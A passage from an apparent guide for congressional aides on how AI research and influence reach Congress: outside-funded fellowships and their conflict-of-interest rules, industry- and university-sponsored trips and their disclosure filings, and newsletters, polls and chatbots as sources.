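An aide can also ask researchers who invited them, whether that person has a bill, who pays for their work, and which parts of their presentation are already public. If a claim is new, the researcher may be willing to put it in a short signed memo with a confidence level for each finding, which the office can send to a second expert. Members who attended alone will often remember the most frightening sentence, so an aide can ask the speaker the next morning what came before and after it.

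## Working with a fellow whose salary comes from outside

Fellows are experts who work in a legislative office for a fixed term, usually about a year, while an outside organisation pays them. (Some short courses for existing staff are also called fellowships.) Fellows read draft bills, meet lobbyists and advise the member, and a fellow may be the only person in the office who can follow a technical paper on AI. The office gets this help almost free, but some funders of AI fellows have money or policy goals at stake in what Congress does about AI.

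### From application to desk

TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, describes its selection process in *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Applicants submit two essays and a technology policy memo, and the first reviewers score them without seeing names. Two interviews and reference checks follow, and the whole process takes eight to ten weeks. Each fellow signs a statement that no conflict of interest prevents them from serving.

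Fellows spend their first three weeks in workshops on how Congress works and on visits to universities, civil society groups and technology companies. They spend the next three weeks looking for an office to join. TechCongress arranges interviews with offices that want a fellow, and either side can turn the other down. A fellow who cares about chip exports will therefore tend to join a committee that already works on them. Early-career fellows serve for about 11 months and mid-career fellows for up to 13, and TechCongress pays their stipends.

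The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, trains them before they start. A notice on a Rutgers University jobs site describes ten weeks of remote, part-time training for the 2027 fellowship and lists no requirement for policy experience.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run the oldest of the three programmes for about 50 years. It can also recruit fellows quickly. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, joined its "rapid response" group of six AI fellows in 2023. Wagstaff's *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026) describes a panel interview on August 15, an offer on August 18 and a flight to Washington on August 30.

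### Which rules cover a fellow in Congress

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023, wrongly cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the mistake about two years later.

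The act lets an employee of a university or a qualifying nonprofit work at a "Federal agency" for up to two years, which can be extended by up to two more. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines the term to include executive agencies, the courts and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. House and Senate offices are not on the list. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not much like the Congressional Budget Office. The act could therefore cover a fellow at the Defense Department or an outside expert at CRS, which is part of the Library of Congress, but almost certainly not a fellow in a member's office.

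House and Senate rules both forbid using private money or free labour to support official work, which they call an unofficial office account. In a 1990 letter to members, the House Ethics Committee wrote that the commission behind the House rule had wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. Both chambers make an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. Fellows also do a great deal of the office's work, so the exception covers them only on a fairly generous reading of "mainly".

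The Senate's rules are stricter on paper. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow whose pay comes primarily from a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. Fellows who work full time for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If a fellow stays more than four weeks, the supervising senator must publicly report who pays the fellow, and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end. Offices file this report, Form 41.6, with the Senate's Office of Public Records. For a Horizon fellow, the source of pay listed would presumably be Horizon, not the donors behind it.

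The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) says members should not give fellows duties that would directly or indirectly benefit their sponsor. In one of its examples, a scientist whose drug company keeps paying her may join the Science Committee if she does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices. The sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing. The Ethics Committee concedes that the House cannot technically enforce its rules against people it does not employ, so it recommends that offices get fellows to agree to the rules. TechCongress requires its fellows to follow both chambers' rules.

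Much of the dispute about AI fellows is about what counts as a funder's interest. A foundation that pays for AI safety research may have nothing to gain financially from a law on AI licences, but it has an obvious interest if policy goals count. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, takes the broader view and told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests.

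The Senate guidance leaves the term undefined and states the restriction in two ways. In the main text, it applies when one company, individual or industry supplies most of the money. In an answer further down the same page, it applies to any outside entity that funds the programme. The difference matters for the AAAS AI group, which got about 35 percent of its money from five technology companies. The restriction probably would not apply to the group under the main text, but the answer would appear to bar its fellows from working on AI at all. An office in doubt should ask the committee for advice before the fellow starts.

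### The three main programmes

| | TechCongress | Horizon | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent size | 16 fellows in January 2026 | 35 fellows in 2026 | 36 in Congress, by Wagstaff's count |
| Where they work | Congress | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | Congress and federal agencies |
| Length | About 11 to 13 months | Up to two years | Usually one year |
| Main funders | Foundations | Open Philanthropy at first; later also funds that pass on other donors' money | Federal government, science foundations and nonprofits; technology companies for part of the 2023 AI group |

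The next TechCongress fellows start in early January 2027. Horizon closed applications for its 2027 class on August 30, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Not all of Horizon's 35 fellows are in Congress.

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 of its 2026 placements, and nine of these fellows have AI among their subjects. Eight of the 15 serve with Democrats, six with Republicans and one with the House Appropriations Committee. At least three had worked at Google, Meta or Microsoft's GitHub, which would not appear in a list of the programme's funders.

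Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, funded the launch of TechCongress, but its founder, Travis Moore, told Politico in 2023 that the organization no longer took corporate money. The Ford Foundation approved $615,000 for it in November 2023, and the Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* records grants of $450,000 each in 2023 and 2026.

Horizon has the least transparent funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first class. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. In 2024 about $10.9 million came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, according to tax filings collected in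 Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both pass on money from donors who aren't named in the filings, so an outsider can't tell how much of the 2024 money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

The programmes are not fully separate either. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a database entry on grants made by Horizon, lists $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. An office that hosts fellows from two programmes may therefore get less variety than it expects.

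### What a fellow does with a new finding

Suppose a fellow hears of the invented preprint about the office log from a former colleague, the programme's alumni or the advocacy group that wants a licensing law. Those contacts have already influenced which papers the fellow sees. A good fellow reads the method section and notices the order to finish at any cost. The fellow writes a memo for the member, explains the limits of the result to the aide who handles technology, and invites the researchers to a call. If the member wants to act, the fellow might help write an oversight letter to the developer, suggest a witness for a hearing, or draft a clause that requires companies to report such tests.

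At each step the fellow can correct a mistake before it reaches the member, or add one that nobody else in the office may be able to spot.

Wagstaff describes the later steps. She worked on AI for Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, in 2023 and 2024. She analysed proposed bills, met companies and constituents, trained the office's staff to use AI and listed ideas for legislation. Kelly told her which ideas to pursue. One of them, teaching the public what AI can and cannot do, became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have the Commerce Department write a national strategy and run a public campaign. Kelly and Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced it on July 30, 2024, about 11 months after Wagstaff flew to Washington. A House version followed in September. In May 2025 sponsors reintroduced it, combined with another AI education bill. TechCongress tells applicants that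 fellows rarely pass a bill during the fellowship.

AI companies would probably have liked this bill, since it asked the government to educate consumers and put no duties on developers. Five of these companies had helped to fund Wagstaff's group, which could explain the idea. But her own interests explain it at least as well, since she has a degree in library science as well as a doctorate in computer science and now advises a university's libraries on AI. Kelly also chose the idea from a list. Nobody could distinguish between these explanations using only the bill and the funding.

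### What the press reported

The October 2023 Politico investigation found that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who worked most closely with Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Sen. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Academic critics told Politico that the network would draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect the biggest companies.

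A Fortune newsletter (2023) then described the organisation as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong for the placements, since Horizon listed its fellows on its website. It fits the funding better, because a visitor to a Senate office would have had no reason to connect a Horizon fellow with Moskovitz.

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, December 2023) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for the AAAS group of six AI fellows. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft and OpenAI, had suggested the group to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July and then asked friends at the companies for money. He said he had done this on his own initiative. The fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of five senators, including Rounds and Kelly.

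The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reported that Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, support export controls on chips. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The article quotes Stretton's complaint that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". He had said this to Politico two years earlier, about Open Philanthropy.

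The programmes and their funders gave similar answers. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it does not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk, does not send fellows to particular offices and has no policy goals. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. AAAS said the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where they went. Several offices replied that the senator makes the decisions and that fellows work under senior staff.

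Some evidence counts against the reply about screening. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The wording about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's page. A programme can also attract like-minded applicants without screening anyone. An effective altruism website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", where people who already worry about those risks are likely to look. But a person close to Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows hold a wide range of views and that some have publicly criticised the more apocalyptic arguments.

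### Whether the money steers the office

The press reports establish who paid the fellows and where they worked. Nobody has shown that a funder told a fellow what to write, or that a member changed position because of a fellow. With the GAIN AI Act, for example, Banks may have wanted a fellow because he already cared about chips and China, and national security hawks with no connection to effective altruism support the same controls.

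A funder could still have influence without giving any instructions. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, an office that spends 10 of its 100 hours on AI would put only four of 40 hours of general help into the subject. If the help is a fellow who can work only on AI, the office cannot move those 40 hours to taxes or farm policy. Even if every other aide stopped working on AI, the office would spend four times as long on it as before. The real effect is usually smaller, since a fellow may have other subjects, as Wagstaff did with space and aviation. A donor who wants Congress to spend more time on AI can probably achieve this by paying for specialists, whatever those specialists believe.

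The same donor may also fund other people who talk to the office. Open Philanthropy gave $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in 2023, and by that year it had given $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In April 2023 a RAND researcher said in an email that he had shared a plan for licensing AI with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. RAND said its funders cannot influence its analysis. Still, if a fellow, a RAND researcher and a Georgetown witness all make the same recommendation, an aide should not assume that they reached it independently.

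Moore argues the opposite, that fellows who understand technology are "firmer checks on special interests". As a House aide, he had to ask a large technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill, and he later founded TechCongress. His claim is plausible, but he has a programme to defend, and it needs testing as much as the critics' claim does.

A reasonable test would compare offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one and did not. Wagstaff reports 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings, which leaves more than 50 offices or committees to compare. Researchers could count AI bills, letters and hearing questions from both groups before, during and after the fellowship year, and check whether they moved towards the funders' positions. Fellows choose among offices and may prefer active ones, which could bias the comparison. Surveying applicants' views before selection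 would test the claim about screening. To trace the money, researchers would need the grant agreements and the names of the original donors.

### What an office can do

Before a fellow starts, the office can ask the programme who supplied more than a tenth of its budget in the past two years, and ask the fellow about recent employers and shareholdings. A Senate office will need some of this for Form 41.6. A House office can ask for the sponsor's written statement. The chief of staff can then write down which subjects the fellow will not handle. The office could keep someone who has just left a developer away from a bill that would directly affect that company, but a ban on all AI work would defeat the purpose of hosting an AI fellow.

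A fellow's next job may matter as much as their last one. According to TechCongress, about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented roles. TechCongress advises fellows on the job search halfway through the fellowship. A fellow who hopes to join a company or advocacy group has a reason to please it, so an office can ask fellows to tell a supervisor when they apply to an organisation with a stake in their work.

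When a fellow writes a memo on a new finding, a second person should read the paper before reading the memo. This could be a CRS analyst, a committee aide or a researcher who disagrees with the paper's conclusions. The second reader is more likely to notice what the fellow left out if the memo has not already shaped their view. The fellow can also list the papers they considered but did not use, and briefly say why. The list takes ten minutes to write, and without it the office cannot see how the fellow chose the papers.

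The office should keep these memos where permanent staff can find them, because most fellows take their knowledge elsewhere within a year or so. According to TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, 30 of the 123 fellows that TechCongress had placed became full-time congressional staff. TechCongress also publishes which offices have fellows and what they work on, which helps researchers with a finding to share. A fellow is often the quickest person to understand the result, but the researcher should also send it to an aide who will still be there next year.

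## Checking who paid for a staff trip or course

Aides also learn about AI on trips and courses that outside organisations pay for. A sponsor flies a group of aides to San Francisco or Boston for a few days, books the hotel and arranges the talks. Aides have to disclose these trips publicly, so it is easier to find out who paid for a trip than who was behind most briefings. The disclosures contain much less information about what the aides heard.

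### What the travel rules allow

The House Committee on Ethics treats travel that someone else pays for as a gift under House Rule 25. An aide must get the committee's approval before accepting a trip, and must apply at least 30 days before departure. The application includes the sponsor's form, an hourly agenda and a list of invitees. The aide's boss certifies that the trip relates to the aide's duties. Within 15 days of returning, the aide files these papers for publication, along with the actual costs and any changes to the agenda.

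The length limit for a trip depends mainly on whether the sponsor employs or retains a registered lobbyist. The House Committee on Ethics' *Travel Regulations* (2021) allow a sponsor to pay for up to 96 hours in the continental United States if it has no lobbyist, but only for a single day of activities and one night in a hotel if it does. The committee may approve a second night if the sponsor offers it unprompted and explains why the aide needs it, for example because of the distance.

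Lobbyists and lobbying firms cannot sponsor trips. A sponsor's lobbyist may name interested aides when the sponsor asks, but may not choose the guests, send the invitations or travel with aides between cities. Universities are exempt from these limits even if they employ lobbyists.

The House Ethics Committee traces the time limits to a 1989 task force, which worried that the public saw such trips as "paid vacations". The committee therefore checks that the trip fits the aide's job and that each day includes enough work. It does not check whether the speakers represent more than one side.

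Questions 8 and 9 of the sponsor's form distinguish between one and two nights. The Clerk of the House has a clear copy, the *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* for a Stanford programme. In Question 8, the sponsor ticks a box to show that it is a university, that it has no lobbyist, or that it has one and is offering a one-day event. In Question 9, a sponsor with a lobbyist ticks no lodging, one night or two nights, and must justify the second night. The Senate's form also requires a reason, as in CES's *Private Sponsor Travel Certification Form* for a technology trade show.

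The ticks are sometimes illegible in scanned filings, but the schedule is a good clue. Activities on two or three days mean that the sponsor is a university or has told the committee that it has no lobbyist. A single working day between two hotel nights suggests that the sponsor has a lobbyist.

### Reading one filing

The Clerk of the House's *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026) covers a trip to San Francisco from April 8 to 10, 2026, by an aide to the House Democratic leader. The sponsor was Software.org, which describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan research organisation. Its full name is "Software.org: the BSA Foundation", and BSA is the Business Software Alliance, a trade association. BSA's chief executive moderated the first dinner. The trip had activities on all three days, which a sponsor with its own lobbyist could not have offered. The foundation of a trade association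 that lobbies can therefore run longer trips than the association itself.

One of the three organisers had a BSA email address and a title that probably refers to government relations, and was due to fly out with the aides. A registered lobbyist would not have been allowed to do that. Many government-relations staff do too little lobbying to have to register, so the title doesn't show whether this organiser was registered, but anyone can look up the name in the public lobbying register.

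Software.org invited about 90 House aides and gave the same reason for inviting each one, their work on technology policy. The list includes staff of both parties' leaders and of the committees that handle AI bills. Eight aides from the House and nine from the Senate went. The aide who made this filing is not on the House invitee list, perhaps because of a late substitution or a clerical error.

The agenda's title is "Enabling Adoption of AI, Agentic Systems, & Emerging Technologies for Economic Growth", so the organisers had a goal in mind. The aides visited Autodesk, Salesforce, SAP, IBM, Adobe, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Oracle. Four of the speakers had job titles in public policy, public affairs or government affairs. The Microsoft entry describes a talk by someone who is not among its listed speakers, so even an hourly agenda is only a rough record of who spoke.

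### Two agendas side by side

A week earlier, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a seminar for congressional staff called "The Future of AI". The papers that the House Committee on Ethics (2026) approved list two sponsors, MIT and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which gave a grant for the seminar. The table compares the two final agendas. It leaves out moderators, welcomes and closing discussions, and counts each lab tour and each dinner with a speaker as a session.

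| | Software.org, April 8–10 | MIT, March 31–April 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 | 16 |
| Speakers | 22 | 29 |
| Speakers from technology companies | 17 | 0 |
| Speakers from a bank, a hospital group and a power company | 3 | 0 |
| Speakers from universities and government | 2 | 29 |
| Sessions described as covering trust, ethics, risks, limits or effects on society | 4 | 5 |
| Sessions described as covering how AI fails or causes harm | 0 | 2 |

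On the Software.org trip, the only two speakers from outside business came from Stanford and a national laboratory, and both talked about quantum computing. Nobody from a university or the government spoke about AI.

A larger share of sessions mentioned ethics or trust on the industry trip (four of ten) than on the university trip (five of sixteen), but the companies were describing their own precautions. Salesforce planned to explain how it builds AI "with trust". Microsoft planned to explain how to use AI responsibly, then give a 45-minute product demonstration. An aide could learn from these talks what precautions companies take, but probably not how often those precautions fail. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, gave no description of its session and may well have discussed attacks.

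The two MIT sessions in the last row were about the strengths and limitations of current models, and about how AI may increase threats to the United States. One of the speakers on models, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These sessions are more useful to someone judging a risk finding, but there were only two of them in three days. Neither agenda has a session on how to read a test of a model's behaviour, so an aide could attend both events and still not know how to judge the invented preprint about the office log.

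MIT also chose its own staff as speakers, except for an Air Force colonel who runs a joint programme with the university. The invitation was described as going only to senior staff who work on AI, but the invitation list has hundreds of names, including a staff assistant. The filing contains an earlier agenda and the final one, which has a note that a flight change cut the last session from an hour to 30 minutes. Aides were to use that session to ask questions about the whole programme.

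These counts use session descriptions that the sponsors wrote in advance, and someone else might classify a few sessions differently. The speaker counts are more reliable and take about ten minutes to make.

### Industry-linked trips in 2025 and 2026

Two Democratic fundraising consultants founded the Innovative Future Collective (IFC), a nonprofit, in December 2024. Moore (2026), in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, reports that the IFC has taken aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, where they visited companies such as Meta, Amazon and Palantir. Twelve of its 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies. Under the House rules, a volunteer who lobbies for other clients does not trigger the one-day limit, but one who lobbies on AI may not help plan a trip about AI.

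IFC's agendas are more varied than its list of advisers suggests. On its San Francisco trip in June 2025, aides were due to hear a lecture by OpenAI's Sam Altman and see a demonstration at Anthropic. The agenda that comes with the Clerk of the House's *House Invitee List* also includes a dinner with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The schedule set aside 45 minutes for Hendrycks's remarks and questions, the same as for Altman's lecture. The list gives the same reason for inviting all 28 people: "Official Duties encompass AI topics".

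The Los Angeles trip in February 2026 had only one working day, with visits to a drone maker, Disney, Universal, Snowflake and a virtual reality company. One traveller was a lawyer for the House Energy and Commerce Committee who works on AI regulation. The Clerk of the House (2026) published costs of about $1,690 for each aide, including $299 a night for the hotel. The San Francisco trip had activities on two days, so IFC may have hired or retained a lobbyist between the two trips.

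The ITI Institute belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that wants federal law to override state AI laws. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the institute took a dozen aides to Austin in late May 2026 for three days with Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The group included lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two Democratic members who lead their party's AI task force. Four days after the aides returned, Reps. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft AI bill. The trade association praised the draft, which would stop states from passing new AI rules for three years.

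The trip cannot have produced most of the 269-page bill, because nobody writes one that long in four days, though the timing looks bad. The aides Shaw describes also work for the committee and for other members, which is a weaker connection than the word "drafting" in the headline suggests. The trip could have had more influence on the revisions, because the subcommittee's lawyers would help with them.

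Center Forward, a centrist group that does not disclose its donors, sent House aides on a trip to Seattle that began July 29. Shaw (2026), in *Dark Money Group Sends Staffers to Tech and Pharma HQs*, identified some of the donors from companies' own disclosures. Salesforce gave $70,000 in the first five months of 2026, and its executives briefed the aides on how Congress should regulate AI. Amazon, another donor, demonstrated delivery drones.

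The group invited an adviser to Trahan for "insights on negotiations for federal regulatory frameworks governing frontier artificial intelligence". That explains why the hosts would want to meet the aide, but has little to do with what the aide might learn.

### Courses at universities and think tanks

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs a three-day boot camp for congressional staff each August. Fifteen House aides are on the 2025 list, and the Clerk of the House's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025) puts the cost for one of them at about $1,700. The programme covers many topics, including chips, health care, schools, energy and national security. One hour is on reducing risk, and its description is mainly about driverless cars and aircraft, biased data and systems that are hard to explain. Another hour is on how governments regulate AI.

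Most of the speakers are academics, but industry gets some of the most prominent slots. OpenAI's finance chief spoke at the main dinner in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the main speaker in 2026 was Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. The business panels in both years included the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that fought SB 1047. Professors can also have commercial interests. Fei-Fei Li, who founded HAI, also runs an AI company, and another lecturer advises the chipmaker TSMC. Stanford's speaker biographies include these details, whereas MIT's agenda gives mostly university titles.

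Universities want things from Congress too. In its welcome letter, HAI argues that American leadership in AI needs sustained investment in academic research, much of which comes from public money. This may be right, but it is also a policy request from the host.

Eight House aides attended a two-day programme on biotechnology run by the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, in February 2026. It had a 45-minute panel on AI and biology and another on biosecurity, and its speakers included a Google executive. The programme is useful background for judging a developer's warning about biological weapons, because much of the difficulty is in the biology.

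Some courses involve no travel. R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* met near the Capitol on six Thursday evenings in June and July 2026, with drinks and off-the-record discussion. R Street, which organised a letter against SB 1047, openly advertises a "market-oriented" view of AI and lists "the pitfalls of picking winners and losers" among its themes. The sample syllabus covers regulation, cybersecurity, elections, energy and public health, but has no session on the risks of frontier models. Because R Street states its view openly, an aide knows the slant in advance, which is harder with a trip presented as neutral.

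### Access or training

Critics think sponsors are buying access. Moore (2025), in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, writes that the trips let executives and lobbyists put their case directly to staff, usually without any watchdog group on the agenda. The Software.org and Center Forward filings support this. The trips' subtler influence on what staff consider normal may matter more. After three days of seeing companies use AI without trouble and hearing about their ethics teams, a staffer may come to see voluntary precautions as the standard way to manage the technology. A bill with mandatory tests could then seem extreme, although nobody on the trip argued against it.

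Defenders of the trips reply that aides need to see the technology, that Congress offers them little technical training of its own, and that the trips are public. The staffing surveys support the point about training, and an aide who has watched an AI agent work will probably ask better questions about one. But aides could take the university courses instead, which last as long as the industry's trips and cost about the same. At Stanford's price, the $1 million that Wilson requested for a training office would pay for nearly 600 aides to take a course.

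The filings contain no information on what aides thought before or after, so they cannot settle the argument. An office probably does best to let aides go but to treat an industry trip as a series of demonstrations. The sponsor has to provide an agenda more than a month ahead, so the aide has time to ask for an independent speaker on failures. IFC's dinner with Hendrycks shows that a sponsor can arrange one. An aide who doesn't get one can call a critic after returning, before repeating anything to the member.

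### What the filings leave out

Filings do not include slides or a record of what anyone said, so an agenda item listed as "a demonstration of AI technology" could be a sales pitch or a frank account of a model's failures. Filings also do not show which aides turned down an invitation or what a host asked for over dinner.

Filings can also omit the original source of the money. Sludge (2026), the news site that published Moore's and Shaw's articles, reports that Google and Amazon partly fund IFC, but the Los Angeles filing names IFC as the only sponsor. This can be within the rules, because a donor counts as a sponsor if its money was for a trip that House staff might join, but general support for the organisation does not have to be listed. These two kinds of funding differ little for a group best known for taking aides on trips. A reader can check the sponsor's website, its tax returns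 and its corporate donors' own disclosures, as Shaw did with Center Forward.

Some filings are incomplete. In the 2025 Stanford papers, the sponsor's form and a page of the traveller's form were missing, according to a file name. Evening courses in Washington do not need a travel filing. The travel regulations do not treat fellows as employees if the House does not pay them, so a year-long fellow on an outside salary could probably take a trip without filing these papers.

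The filings also arrive late. The aides who went to Austin returned around May 31 and had until mid-June to file. By then, the draft bill had been public for more than a week. A colleague who wants to know sooner can ask the aide for the agenda.

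## Reading AI research through newsletters, the press and chatbots

A morning newsletter can reach every office in Congress, while a sponsored trip takes only a dozen or so aides. People in Washington often say that staff learn about AI research mainly from newsletters and the trade press. This is plausible because aides have little time for papers, but the surveys that might support it cover general reading habits or chatbot use.

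### What the pollsters asked

Some time after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Avoq, a communications and lobbying firm, surveyed 200 people it regards as Washington policy insiders, half of them Republicans and half Democrats. PR Daily's *Where D.C. insiders get their news* reports that about 65 percent read political newsletters every day, down from roughly 75 percent a year earlier. If the earlier sample was the same size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to nine points, so the decline is probably real but may be small. Newsletters ranked just behind search engines and news sites as a source of general news, and were more popular with Republicans than with Democrats.

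Avoq's insiders can include advocates and other political professionals as well as staff. *Surround Sound* (2019), an older poll, reports some results for congressional staff separately. The Public Affairs Council, an association for people who do lobbying and public relations, polled 87 congressional staff and 86 federal employees. Of all respondents, 90 percent trusted the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and 88 percent trusted the Congressional Research Service. About 80 percent trusted trade associations, and about the same share trusted think tanks, compared with 61 percent for lobbyists and 55 percent for online sources outside the news media. Among the congressional staff, 81 percent thought that think tank reports influenced members' positions, though with only 87 people that figure could be off by about eight points in either direction. The poll also predates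 ChatGPT, and its published results do not mention newsletters.

The largest and most recent survey, by Penta Group, a consultancy that does opinion research for companies, covered 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, which puts AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least daily. Daily use was higher among Republicans (69 percent) than Democrats (57 percent), and 13 percent of Democrats did not use AI at work, compared with 5 percent of Republicans.

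A ten-point rise is far more than chance would produce in samples of this size, if Penta chose both samples in the same way. The article says that 42 percent use AI for background research on policies, but also that roughly three in ten use it to help gather background information, and it does not explain the difference. It does not separate congressional staff from agency officials, who may have different tools and rules. Penta gave the data to Axios alone, so the survey is itself an unreviewed finding that reached Congress through a newsletter company.

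Avoq's 2026 survey found that 96 percent of insiders use AI tools "personally or professionally", according to the firm's announcement, carried by Agility PR. That figure would include people who use AI only outside work. The announcement gives no sample size. It reports that Republicans were more willing than Democrats to rely on AI for research and for summarising documents, and that Republicans read newsletters much more than other news sources.

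None of these pollsters asked about AI research. Their results also don't show that chatbots are replacing newsletters, because different firms questioned different groups in different years. To test the common claim, a pollster could ask aides to name the last AI finding they put in a memo, where they first heard of it and whether they opened the original paper. Until someone does that, the evidence shows at most that many staff read newsletters and a growing number consult chatbots.

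### Who writes the newsletters and who pays

Politico Playbook, Punchbowl News AM and Axios's morning emails are general political newsletters that cover leadership fights, schedules and the progress of bills. Companies with business before Congress buy much of the advertising. The newsletters cover research when it has become a political story.

Paid policy services follow a subject more closely, but they mostly cover procedure. *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation* (Culhane, 2024) is a typical issue of Politico's Morning Tech for subscribers. Its lead story was a hearing on AI in scientific research, and the rest covered internet subsidies, a lawsuit over location data, the day's events and people changing jobs. Two items were about BSA, the trade association behind the Software.org trip. The issue described no research results. Sen. John Hickenlooper's office keeps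 a copy on the senator's website, presumably because one item covered his proposals on AI, which suggests that offices also read these newsletters closely for coverage of their own members.

MLex, a rival service, sells subscriptions to businesses with the line "Know what others in the room don't". Its reporting on procedure can be very useful, as with the Senate bill discussed below.

Some newsletters come from people whose clients want to influence the bills. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), by a public-affairs firm, reported in June that the sponsors of one proposal were seeking feedback and had set no deadline, which is useful to a client who wants a clause changed. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a monthly digest, has four writers, two of whom work for a consulting firm that advises foundations and nonprofits on technology policy. The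 roundup discloses this in a note at the top. Both digests can be accurate, but an aide should expect each to cover the bills that its writers' clients care about.

Specialist AI newsletters are the most likely to describe actual research. Import AI, started by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who has also led its policy work, summarises new papers and links to them. Clark's employer is public knowledge, readers can check each summary against the paper, and a company insider may understand a paper better than a political reporter would. But critics of such newsletters object that a person with a large stake in one developer is choosing which results matter. It is harder to check which papers the writer left out, so an aide who reads Import AI should also read someone with no stake in Anthropic.

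Philanthropists pay for other specialist coverage. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI and politics, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that also places reporters in established newsrooms. Tarbell has received money from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for Horizon's first class of fellows. Critics argue that funders who already believe AI could be catastrophic are paying for news that supports that belief. Tarbell replies, much as Horizon does, that funders have no say over its stories.

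Transformer's September 4, 2026 issue has evidence both for and against funder influence on its coverage. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, called recent events in AI "extremely concerning and extremely pressing", an opinion the funders probably share. But the issue also quoted an investor who called the alarm "another Covid hoax", linked to an article advising readers not to panic about persuasive AI, and reported that the safety bills were not advancing. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, later attacked Anthropic's draft bill as weak, although Open Philanthropy's main donor was an early investor in the company. This is poor evidence that a funder controls the coverage, but the funding may still affect how much coverage there is and how alarming a week in AI looks to someone who reads only Transformer.

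Commercial outlets have ties to the industry too. According to Culhane's issue, Microsoft was teaming up with Semafor, a news site with a Washington newsletter, to help the site adopt generative AI. Semafor later broke several of the stories about AI safety talks in the Senate.

### How a finding becomes news

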